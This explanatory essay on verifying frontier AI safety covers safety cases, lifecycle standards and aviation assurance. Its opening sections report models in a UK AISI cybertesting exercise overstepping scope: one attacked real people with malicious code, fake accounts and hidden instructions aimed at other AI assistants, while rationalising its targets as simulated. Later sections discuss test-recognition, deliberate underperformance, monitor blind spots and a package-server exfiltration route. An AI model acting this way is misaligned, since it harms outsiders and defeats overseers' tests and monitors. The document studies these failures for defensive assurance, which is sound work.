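The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced both problems after one of its own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tested models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. Models that were supposed to attack only the targets in an exercise had acted against real people and organisations.

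According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Testers can quickly find a fault this common. At that rate, the chance that ten runs will all be clean is only about 9%.

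During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that was an honest mistake. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so that it can continue with less text in memory. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

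With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's answers were often correct, but they did not predict what it did in the middle of a long job. A developer that tested only the answers would have concluded that the model understood the limits of its task. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for three of them the gap almost disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

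The model's justifications were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence, although many human programmers keep such a file. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but concede that their evidence for the cause is indirect because they lack details of the training.

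To find out whether the incident was isolated, they also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran each several times on eight models. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
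|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

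For Opus 5.5, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 1% if all 300 runs are independent. The runs consist of three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If attempts at the same exercise always turned out alike, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to exercises of this kind.

The two zeros in the table also have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past them, which may partly explain why the rate rises to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it reasoned that the attack would be wrong, which ought to be a more durable reason.

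The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to almost nothing comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.

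Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers against discarding runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Models also mention simulations when the work is real. Mythos 5's reasoning described real people as simulated, and OpenAI has found models describing their surroundings as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Bad behaviour in a test run that mentions a simulation is still evidence of a fault, but good behaviour by a model that has recognised the test is much weaker evidence of safety. Recognition therefore weakens the case for releasing a model more than the case for stopping one.

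### Safety that depends on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's models as of July. Its argument about misalignment starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it raised this to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

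METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

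If a model can't do something even when skilled testers try hard to make it, its own tendencies and its users' intentions matter little, and testers don't have to sample every possible prompt. This kind of test supports verification because testers can check the model against a stated limit, such as "The model shall not be able to complete this attack with these tools within ten hours."

But the support is temporary, and it depends on how well the testers draw out what the model can do. They may miss a better prompt, or the model may underperform on purpose. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is safe in that area because it lacks dangerous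 abilities.

Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), giving it better access than it had for the first review, published two weeks earlier. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it was less comfortable than before about how close they were to Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

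Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise for anyone to verify properly. Cotra would rather see outsiders investigate particular questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. AISI's replays come close to this. The investigators tested a specific explanation by changing the information available to the model and checking whether its behaviour changed. A reviewer who has only a company's report cannot do this.

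### Safeguards that engineers can check separately

If tests show too little about the model, a developer can rely more on the equipment around it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard where producing a good result is difficult but checking it is simpler. With network isolation, for example, engineers can read the settings, understand why they block a connection, and then try to make that connection from inside. This is verification in much the same sense as for an autopilot, because it combines understanding with testing.

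AISI similarly concluded from its incident that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The first warning in July also came from unusual data transfers, which security staff could detect without judging what the model intended.

Safeguards that interpret text are harder to verify. Suppose two classifiers each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same request one time in a million. But both might miss a request that is disguised or written in an unusual language, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples. To support the one-in-a-million rate directly, a tester would need to run about 3 million dangerous requests without a shared miss.

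A monitor can also fail because it relies on the model's account of what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that checks where data goes does not depend on the model's reasoning, but it covers fewer kinds of harm.

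### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could in principle give developers the kind of understanding that aircraft engineers rely on. It might also help when a model can recognize that it is being tested. If researchers could find the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, they could suppress it, repeat the test and see whether the model behaved worse.

At present, interpretability mostly helps testers decide where to look for problems. It is less useful for ruling them out. The "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o became more active before behavioural tests showed any problem. Such an increase would be a good reason to investigate a model. Low activity is weaker evidence that a model has no fault, since a different fault might not involve that feature. Before interpretability could support verification, researchers would need to show that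 a harmful behaviour can't occur without some internal sign that they know how to detect.

The written reasoning that AISI studied has a similar weakness. It was essential for explaining the incident, but it came from the models under investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues had no clear way to verify it.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model gradually, first to its own staff, then to vetted customers, then to the public, and watch for failures at each step. This largely solves the problem of realistic inputs, because the inputs come from real use. Gradual release is validation rather than verification, and it can reveal requirements nobody thought to write, as OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model did.

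Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how large each step should be. Suppose a model has done 10,000 hours of work for staff without a serious failure.

| Next stage | Chance of no serious failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 91% |
| 10,000 hours | 50% |
| 100,000 hours | 9% |
| 10 million hours | 0.1% |

These figures are too pessimistic if the developer has other good reasons to trust the model, and too optimistic if customers use it in riskier ways than staff do. Still, they show that a month of internal use without failures is weak evidence about how a release to millions of people will go. Releasing in smaller steps helps because the developer can find a fault and stop while fewer people are exposed. If nobody intervened, a faulty model would eventually cause just as many failures.

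Staged release depends on noticing failures, and some are hard to notice. Anthropic did not disclose its fourth incident, which happened in January, until September. An attacker may also behave like an ordinary customer until the model is widely available, so the early stages would contain no sign of the attack.

Staged release also works only for harms that people can survive and repair. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish failures from which a system can recover with tolerable losses from irreversible ones, such as the loss of secret information. If an agent deletes a file, the developer can restore it from a backup and change the agent before the next stage. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the first clear evidence from use may be an outbreak.

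## How following a process differs from showing that a system is safe

A developer can claim that a project carried out the required processes, and can also claim that the finished model is safe enough for a particular use. An auditor can check the first claim against the project's records. The second is a prediction about what will happen when people use the model, and the records support it only if someone can explain how they relate to the danger.

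A developer can follow its processes correctly and still have an unsafe system. Suppose it requires a classifier to block at least 99% of a fixed set of 5,000 dangerous requests. Trained staff test the right version by an approved procedure, and the classifier blocks 4,970 requests (99.4%). A second team checks the result and a manager signs the report. The developer has done its verification, quality assurance and configuration management properly. But its model also accepts photographs, and the classifier reads only typed text, so anyone who photographs a handwritten dangerous request gets an answer.

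The processes still have some value as evidence, because they show that the 99.4% figure was measured correctly and applies to the classifier on sale. They provide no evidence about photographs. A careless team could also release a harmless model without keeping any records, but it would then have no way to convince anyone that the model was harmless.

### What the standards require for safety

MIL-STD-499A treats safety as one of several engineering specialties that a contractor has to integrate. The method for handling hazards is in MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, which also dates from 1969. Engineers list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, and remove it from the design if they can. If they can't, they try safety devices, then warnings, then training and procedures. Under the 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, someone with the proper authority has to accept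 the remaining risk before the system exposes people to it.

This is much closer to a claim about the system than a management plan is. For software, though, MIL-STD-882E relies less on probabilities, because engineers can rarely estimate how often a program will fail. Instead, the severity of the possible harm and the amount of control the software has together determine how much analysis and testing engineers must do. An AI agent that acts without supervision has a great deal of control, so it would need the most analysis and testing. But a team could do all of it and still not know how likely the harm was, so its claim about safety would partly be a claim that it had followed a process.

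The 15026 family of international standards connects claims about a system to the lifecycle. Part 2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case. Part 4, which ISO/IEC/IEEE revised in 2021, contains a *process view*, a set of activities selected from existing processes to serve one purpose, in this case supporting a claim about the system. Part 4 gives advice on 25 of the 30 processes in the 2015 edition of ISO 15288, from acquisition to disposal.

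However, the connection is optional. An organisation can record the results of its lifecycle work in an assurance case, but it may apply any part of the family on its own, so a developer could follow Part 4 without writing the kind of assurance case that Part 2 describes.

### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because its readers assume the system is unsafe until a good argument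 convinces them otherwise.

A case consists of *claims* about the system, *evidence* such as test results, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claims. In the classifier example, the evidence is "it blocked 99.4% of the set" and the claim might be "the public can't get dangerous help from this model". Anyone who wrote out the argument would have to state the assumption that all requests arrive as typed text, and a reviewer could then ask whether that was true.

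Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. It allows only five kinds of step, so authors have fewer ways to construct an argument and reviewers know what to look for. Each step should normally be *deductive*, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. Anyone can attach a *defeater*, a stated doubt about any part of the argument, and the authors must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk before they finish the case. The whole argument should be strong enough that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the conclusion.

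### A small case for internal deployment

In this invented example, a company wants 50 of its engineers to try a new coding model on confidential code for 40 working days. Each engineer will give the model ten tasks a day, for a total of 20,000. The company worries that the model might send some of the code to an outside computer. The table shows how the company might use the five kinds of step.

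| Kind of step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Concretion (making a vague claim precise) | Replaces "safe for internal use" with "the chance that the model sends confidential code outside the company during the trial is below 5%" |
| Decomposition (splitting a claim into parts) | Reasons that code leaks only if the model tries to send it and the network filter fails to block the attempt |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches two test reports: the model made no attempt in 3,000 tasks, and the filter blocked all 3,000 transfers that testers staged |
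| Substitution (moving from what a test measured to what matters) | Concludes that in real use the model will try in at most 0.1% of tasks, and the filter will miss at most 0.1% of attempts |
| Calculation | Multiplies the figures to get the risk for the whole trial |

The two figures of 0.1% are the 95% upper bounds for 3,000 clean tests. The calculation is:

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.02

The company should therefore expect at most 0.02 leaks, so the chance of a leak is at most 2%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 90% confident in the result.

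The decomposition also needs what Assurance 2.0 calls a *side-claim*, a condition that has to hold for the step to be deductive. Here, the side-claim is that every route out of the company goes through the filter. An engineer attaches a defeater: "The model can also reach the outside through the server that supplies software packages." OpenAI's agents used a similar route in July. To check, the engineer asks the server for a nonexistent package whose name contains a sentence of secret text. The server forwards the request to the internet without sending it through the filter, and the sentence appears in the log of an outside computer.

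This defeats the case. Both test reports are still accurate, but on the open route the filter might miss every attempt, and the calculation becomes:

20,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 20

Twenty leaks is an upper limit and the true number might be zero, but the company can no longer claim that the chance is below 5%. Another 3,000 tests of the filter would not help. Instead, the company replaces the server with a fixed copy of approved packages that has no outside connection, repeats the engineer's check and searches for other routes. It keeps the defeater and its answer in the case so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the company dealt with it.

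A second defeater is that the model may have recognised the test tasks and behaved better in them than it will at work. The company can't refute this, so it works out how much this could raise the chance of a leak. If the model tried to send code in 1% of real tasks, the chance of a leak during the trial could be nearly 20%. The company therefore cuts the trial to ten engineers for ten days, or 1,000 tasks. The 5% claim now holds as long as the model tries to send code in fewer than 50 of those tasks. The head of security signs to accept the risk that it will try more often.

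The engineers in the trial don't need to read all this. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the people who deploy a system a short *sentencing statement* of why the system is safe and under what conditions. Here, the conditions might be that the engineers use only the approved packages and stop after 1,000 tasks.

### Proposals for frontier models

Buhl and colleagues made an early argument for using safety cases in frontier AI. They argue that a safety case has to be about outcomes, so it isn't enough to show that the design follows a standard or that the developer used the best available tests. If the case relies on the developer having followed its own safety framework, it also has to justify that framework, for example by explaining why a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

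Their sketch of a case sets a limit of one chance in ten million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence is capability tests and outside red-teaming. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once either allowance is used up, the developer has to write a new case.

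The hardest step in the sketch is getting from the tests to the figure of one in ten million. No feasible amount of testing could support that figure directly, so it would have to come from a well-founded theory of which abilities a catastrophe requires. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for 2024 models.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticise how AI researchers have since applied the idea. They mainly object that most of these cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. They point out that in aerospace, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. They also found a published case that gives evidence,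 but no argument, for the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. If AI developers keep the name but drop the methods those industries use, that record is no longer a reason to adopt safety cases.

Their own version starts from the goal that the model "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and examines two hazardous events: *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the case presents controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For example, the developer can't filter all dangerous knowledge about weapons out of the pretraining data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect,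 it also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named *risk owner* then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

This corrects the timing and makes someone accountable for the result. But a list of controls at each stage is mostly a record of what the developer did. To support the safety claim, the case would also have to show how much risk remains after two imperfect kinds of training. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

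They also rely on a British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They note that an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinitely severe, and suggest that this rule eases the problem. The rule doesn't seem to help, because no finite effort is disproportionate to reducing the risk of an infinite harm. Someone would first have to decide how small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

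In its guidelines for training runs, from 28 September 2026, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and for now asks only for structured safety documentation. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, this documentation should cover training for alignment, containment and live monitoring. Someone else on the team then writes a *dissent report*, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the team running the training has to respond.

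The documentation next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety argument, and the company counts this in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument.

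These guidelines address much of the York criticism, because they apply before and during training. The dissent report works like a search for defeaters. But none of the guidelines sets a limit on acceptable risk. A team could write its documentation, answer the dissent report and get its approvals with a weak safety argument.

### The Nimrod and the risk of paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish".

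The aircraft's maker, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to the passages quoted in London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They were looking for confirmation of that belief, and they missed the main dangers.

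Assurance 2.0 includes a check that might have weakened that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby, who regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flawed fleet has a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year. The chance that it would nevertheless fly for 30 years without one is

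0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

A fleet without the flaw would almost certainly have a clean record too, so someone who began with even odds that the fleet was sound should end up only about 65% confident (1 ÷ 1.55). Thirty years of clean record hardly distinguishes a sound aircraft from one with a rare and deadly fault.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, and that the loss would then have been avoidable. This finding supports doing safety cases well, but the Nimrod also gives reason to doubt that people will, since an experienced manufacturer, a ministry and an independent adviser together did not.

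Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence on whether they are. Practitioners who spend years writing safety cases may be biased in their favor.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that the harm comes from "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision. But they are describing how the method should work, while Greenblatt is worried about how companies would use it. A commercial developer usually hopes to conclude that its model is ready, so it has at least as much reason for confirmation bias as the Nimrod's makers.

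Bloomfield and Rushby recommend having someone argue a counter-case, that the system is unsafe. This may be a better protection than good intentions. OpenAI's dissent report is a modest version of a counter-case, and the report would probably work better if its author came from outside the company and lost nothing when a run stopped.

A more basic problem, raised in Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let work continue, and Westover expects companies to carry on as dangerously as before, now with the reviewers' approval. Safety cases tied to deployment may also stop a company too late, and they do nothing about the theft of its algorithms.

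In principle, the burden of proof answers the first point, because the developer has to stop if nobody can make a compelling case. Westover predicts that reviewers won't enforce this, and nothing in the method can make them. OpenAI's guidelines partly address lateness because they apply to training. A case about containment can cover theft if it includes thieves among the hazards.

Westover would prefer simple limits for now, such as a rule that developers may not use any model less than six months old for AI research. An inspector can check this rule without judging an argument. Safety cases were meant to improve on fixed rules of this kind, because a company could obey the rule and still do something dangerous with a seven-month-old model. But where no convincing argument is available, a crude limit that people enforce may well prevent more harm than a sophisticated safety case that they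 approve without proper scrutiny.

### Whether a safety case can replace a lifecycle

A safety case needs a lifecycle because it depends on work that must happen before and after anyone writes it. Bloomfield and Rushby count configuration management among the minimum conditions for trusting any system. Some evidence also exists only if someone collects it as the work happens. A developer that didn't log which older model generated its training data can't reconstruct the log when a reviewer asks for it a year later.

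The coding trial's safety case also depends on the lifecycle after approval. The case relies on the package server staying disconnected from the internet. If a technician reconnects the server in the second week, the argument fails, even though the document has not changed. The company needs a procedure requiring the technician to ask first, a person who knows that the case depends on the server, and someone who can stop the trial. The lifecycle provides all three. It also organises the records and sets the decision points, but any reason to believe that the system is safe comes from the safety case.

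A developer may not need all thirty processes of ISO 15288 for this purpose. It is better to choose among them by asking which claim would lose its support if a process stopped than by dropping whatever is inconvenient. For the coding trial, configuration management, verification and risk management each support a claim. Portfolio management, the process for choosing which projects to fund, supports none, so the developer could leave it out of its safety work and record why.

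A developer also has to decide what the case should cover. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that assurance starts with drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks unaddressed, and one that is too wide makes the developer answer for things it can't control. Long, a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, doubts that engineers yet know how to apply assurance methods to advanced AI. In the coding trial, the first draft put the package server outside the boundary, and the mistake was easy to correct because the company owned the server. Drawing the boundary would be much harder for an agent that can use any service on the internet.

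The best time to start the case is before the main training run. At that point the developer can argue only that the model will be contained, so it would leave the claims about the model's behaviour open and record what evidence would settle each one and what result would refute it. If those claims are still open when the model is ready for staff to use, the case for internal deployment has failed, and the model should stay in isolation.

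## Lifecycles adapted to machine learning, and a worked plan for a frontier model

Leaving safety claims open until a model exists is an extreme form of a problem software engineers had in the 1980s, when most acquisition standards expected detailed specifications before anyone wrote code. Engineers have since adapted the lifecycle several times, first for software that nobody can fully specify in advance and later for machine learning. These adaptations handle repeated cycles well and learned behaviour fairly well, but they mostly rule out open-ended use.

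### Planning around the largest risk

The established alternative to a single pass through the phases is the *spiral model*, which Barry Boehm developed at the defence company TRW. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) describes a project as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the team sets goals for part of the product, lists ways to meet them and identifies what it is most unsure about. It then reduces that uncertainty cheaply, perhaps with a prototype, simulation or user survey, before building anything larger. At the end of the cycle, the main people concerned review the results and either commit to the next cycle or stop.

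*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) gives an example of what this can save. In the early 1980s, TRW and a government customer signed a contract for an information system that would respond in less than one second. The project had produced two thousand pages of requirements by the time the software architects found that this would take a custom design costing nearly $100 million. A prototype then showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90% of the time, which cut the cost to $30 million. If the team had built the prototype first, it would not have needed most of those pages.

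Boehm still recommends a single pass when the team can know the requirements in advance and those requirements hide no serious risks, will change little and suit all stakeholders. The team must also know the right architecture and have enough time. A frontier model fails at least the first two conditions. The spiral also suits AI developers because they mostly build for themselves, and Boehm found it easier to use on internal projects than under contracts, which have to define what the supplier will deliver. The Pentagon nevertheless adapted the spiral for buying weapons, according to Washington Technology's *What is spiral development?* (2003).

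One difficulty is that Boehm's cycles rely on cheap experiments to reveal risks before developers commit to the project. A slow prototype of an information system harms nobody, but the most informative experiment for a frontier model is often to train it, which may itself create the danger. Developers therefore have to put containment in place before they run the experiment.

Another difficulty is that Boehm defines a risk as something that can make the *project* miss its goals. He measures it as the probability of a loss times its size, and recommends testing until the combined risk from defects and delay is lowest. Suppose that four more weeks of tests would cut the chance of a serious misuse incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost the company $1 billion, and each week of delay costs it $40 million. (All these figures are invented.)

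Benefit of testing: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

Cost of delay: 4 × $40 million = $160 million

On these figures, the company should release the model now. But if an incident would also cost other people $50 billion, the benefit of testing rises to $510 million, and the company should wait. The decision depends on whose losses the company counts, and the victims of a future cyberattack take no part in the review.

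The spiral model also depends on people who can recognise the largest risk. Boehm warned in 1988 that inexperienced teams may describe the parts they understand in great detail and leave the dangerous ones vague, which gives an illusion of progress. An AI developer could make the same mistake by specifying its model's tone of voice in detail and containment only vaguely.

Boehm later added three milestones because the original spiral had no fixed points for commitment. At the first two, the participants judge a written argument that the project can meet its requirements within its budget and schedule, and they rework the plans if the argument fails. In *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model*, Boehm also treats a shortage of evidence as a risk in its own right. This rule is useful for frontier AI, where a weak test that finds no danger can otherwise be mistaken for evidence of safety. Boehm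 also lists imitations of the spiral to avoid, including "impeccable spiral plans with no commitment to managing the risks identified".

### What ISO/IEC 5338 adds

ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), is the most direct adaptation of ISO 15288. It keeps the thirty processes and adds three.

*Knowledge acquisition* means collecting expertise and putting it into a form a system can use. It matters most for systems that follow human-written rules, so it adds little for a frontier model. *AI data engineering* covers acquiring and preparing data. *Continuous validation* means testing a model after deployment, even if the model has stopped learning, because the world around it can change. For example, if customers start paying by phone, the inputs to a credit-card fraud detector no longer resemble its training data, which engineers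 call *data drift*. If thieves adopt a pattern of purchases that used to be innocent, the right answer for that pattern has changed, which is *concept drift*.

ISO/IEC add advice but no new tasks for many of the original processes. For example, they advise planners to leave room for experiments and teams to document those experiments so that nobody repeats them. The conformance rule is stricter than the one in ISO 15288, because a developer has to carry out every process, activity and task or record why one is irrelevant. That would make it harder to leave out risk management without a record.

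ISO/IEC 5338 doesn't assume that a system has a narrow function, and it expects requirements to change as people use the system. But continuous validation compares a model's inputs and outputs with what its developer expected. The fraud detector's developer knows roughly what both should look like. Users give a general-purpose model new kinds of tasks every day, most of them harmless, so unfamiliar input doesn't reliably indicate a problem. The developer can still monitor narrower quantities, such as the share of dangerous test requests that a classifier blocks.

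The example lifecycle in ISO/IEC 5338 also places the main test of a model just before deployment, which is late for a model that can reach the internet during training. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) similarly notes that the general AI lifecycle used by NIST, the American standards agency, may differ from how developers build frontier models.

ISO/IEC 5338 is still in its first edition, published in 2023, but two standards it depends on are being amended. ISO/IEC's draft *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) adds terms for generative AI. Voting closed in November 2025 on ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 1* (2025), which also covers generative AI, and by 2026 ISO/IEC had begun a second amendment. The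 new definitions will help people describe a frontier model consistently, but people must still decide what each lifecycle process should require of it.

### Methods that start from a stated function

Aviation has gone further in replacing the evidence that engineers lose when a system learns its behaviour. Engineers normally trace each piece of flight software to a requirement, but they can't do this for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed *learning assurance*, which relies instead on evidence about the data and the training.

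Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The company first states what the system does and the conditions in which it will operate, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. It then shows that its photographs cover those conditions, that it controlled the training, and that the network works on runways it has never seen and in glare or light rain. Finally, it checks that the network installed on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one it trained. EASA draws this process as a W rather than the usual V because the company verifies the network twice, after training and after installation.

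The method depends on a stated function and a known setting. EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Without a declared domain, nobody can judge whether the data are representative. EASA also sorts AI systems into levels, from those that only gather information to those that act with little or no human intervention. A frontier model might summarise weather reports for one customer and run an unsupervised maintenance system for another, so its level depends on how each customer uses it.

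One of EASA's principles transfers well. If people independently check everything a tool produces, the tool may not need approval of its own. If they rely on its output in safety-related work without checking it, they should *qualify* the tool, that is, show that it is reliable enough for that use. An AI developer could apply this to the older models that write its training data and grade its tests.

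In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it released draft guidance that widens the method to cover reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. But *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is also moving towards requirements for particular domains. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would fit the general framework to each area of aviation.

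The industry standard has taken longer. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019 and expected to publish its main guidelines in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists them as a draft due on 31 December 2026, seven years after the committee was set up.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument for the safety case.

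For a driverless car, engineers might start with the requirement that the car stop for anyone on a crossing. They turn this into a requirement on the camera software, such as detecting a pedestrian from 50 metres away, then argue that the training images include enough people with umbrellas, wheelchairs and prams. The people who verify the software use images that its developers have not seen. In the last stage, the engineers check that the software still works in the car.

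AMLAS assumes that someone has already worked out what the whole system must do to be safe, and in what setting. If nobody has, the engineers have no requirement to pass down to the model and no way to argue that the data are complete. Even then, keeping the final tests away from the people who train the model is good practice. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, start their frontier safety case from two catastrophic hazards instead of a function. This gives them a starting point, but the range of possible uses is still open-ended.

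The adaptation closest to an ordinary systems-engineering lifecycle comes from military AI. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, propose four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy. At every stage, the project checks the law and policy that apply, prepares the people involved, and assesses risk. It must assign responsibility for each of these activities and record who holds it.

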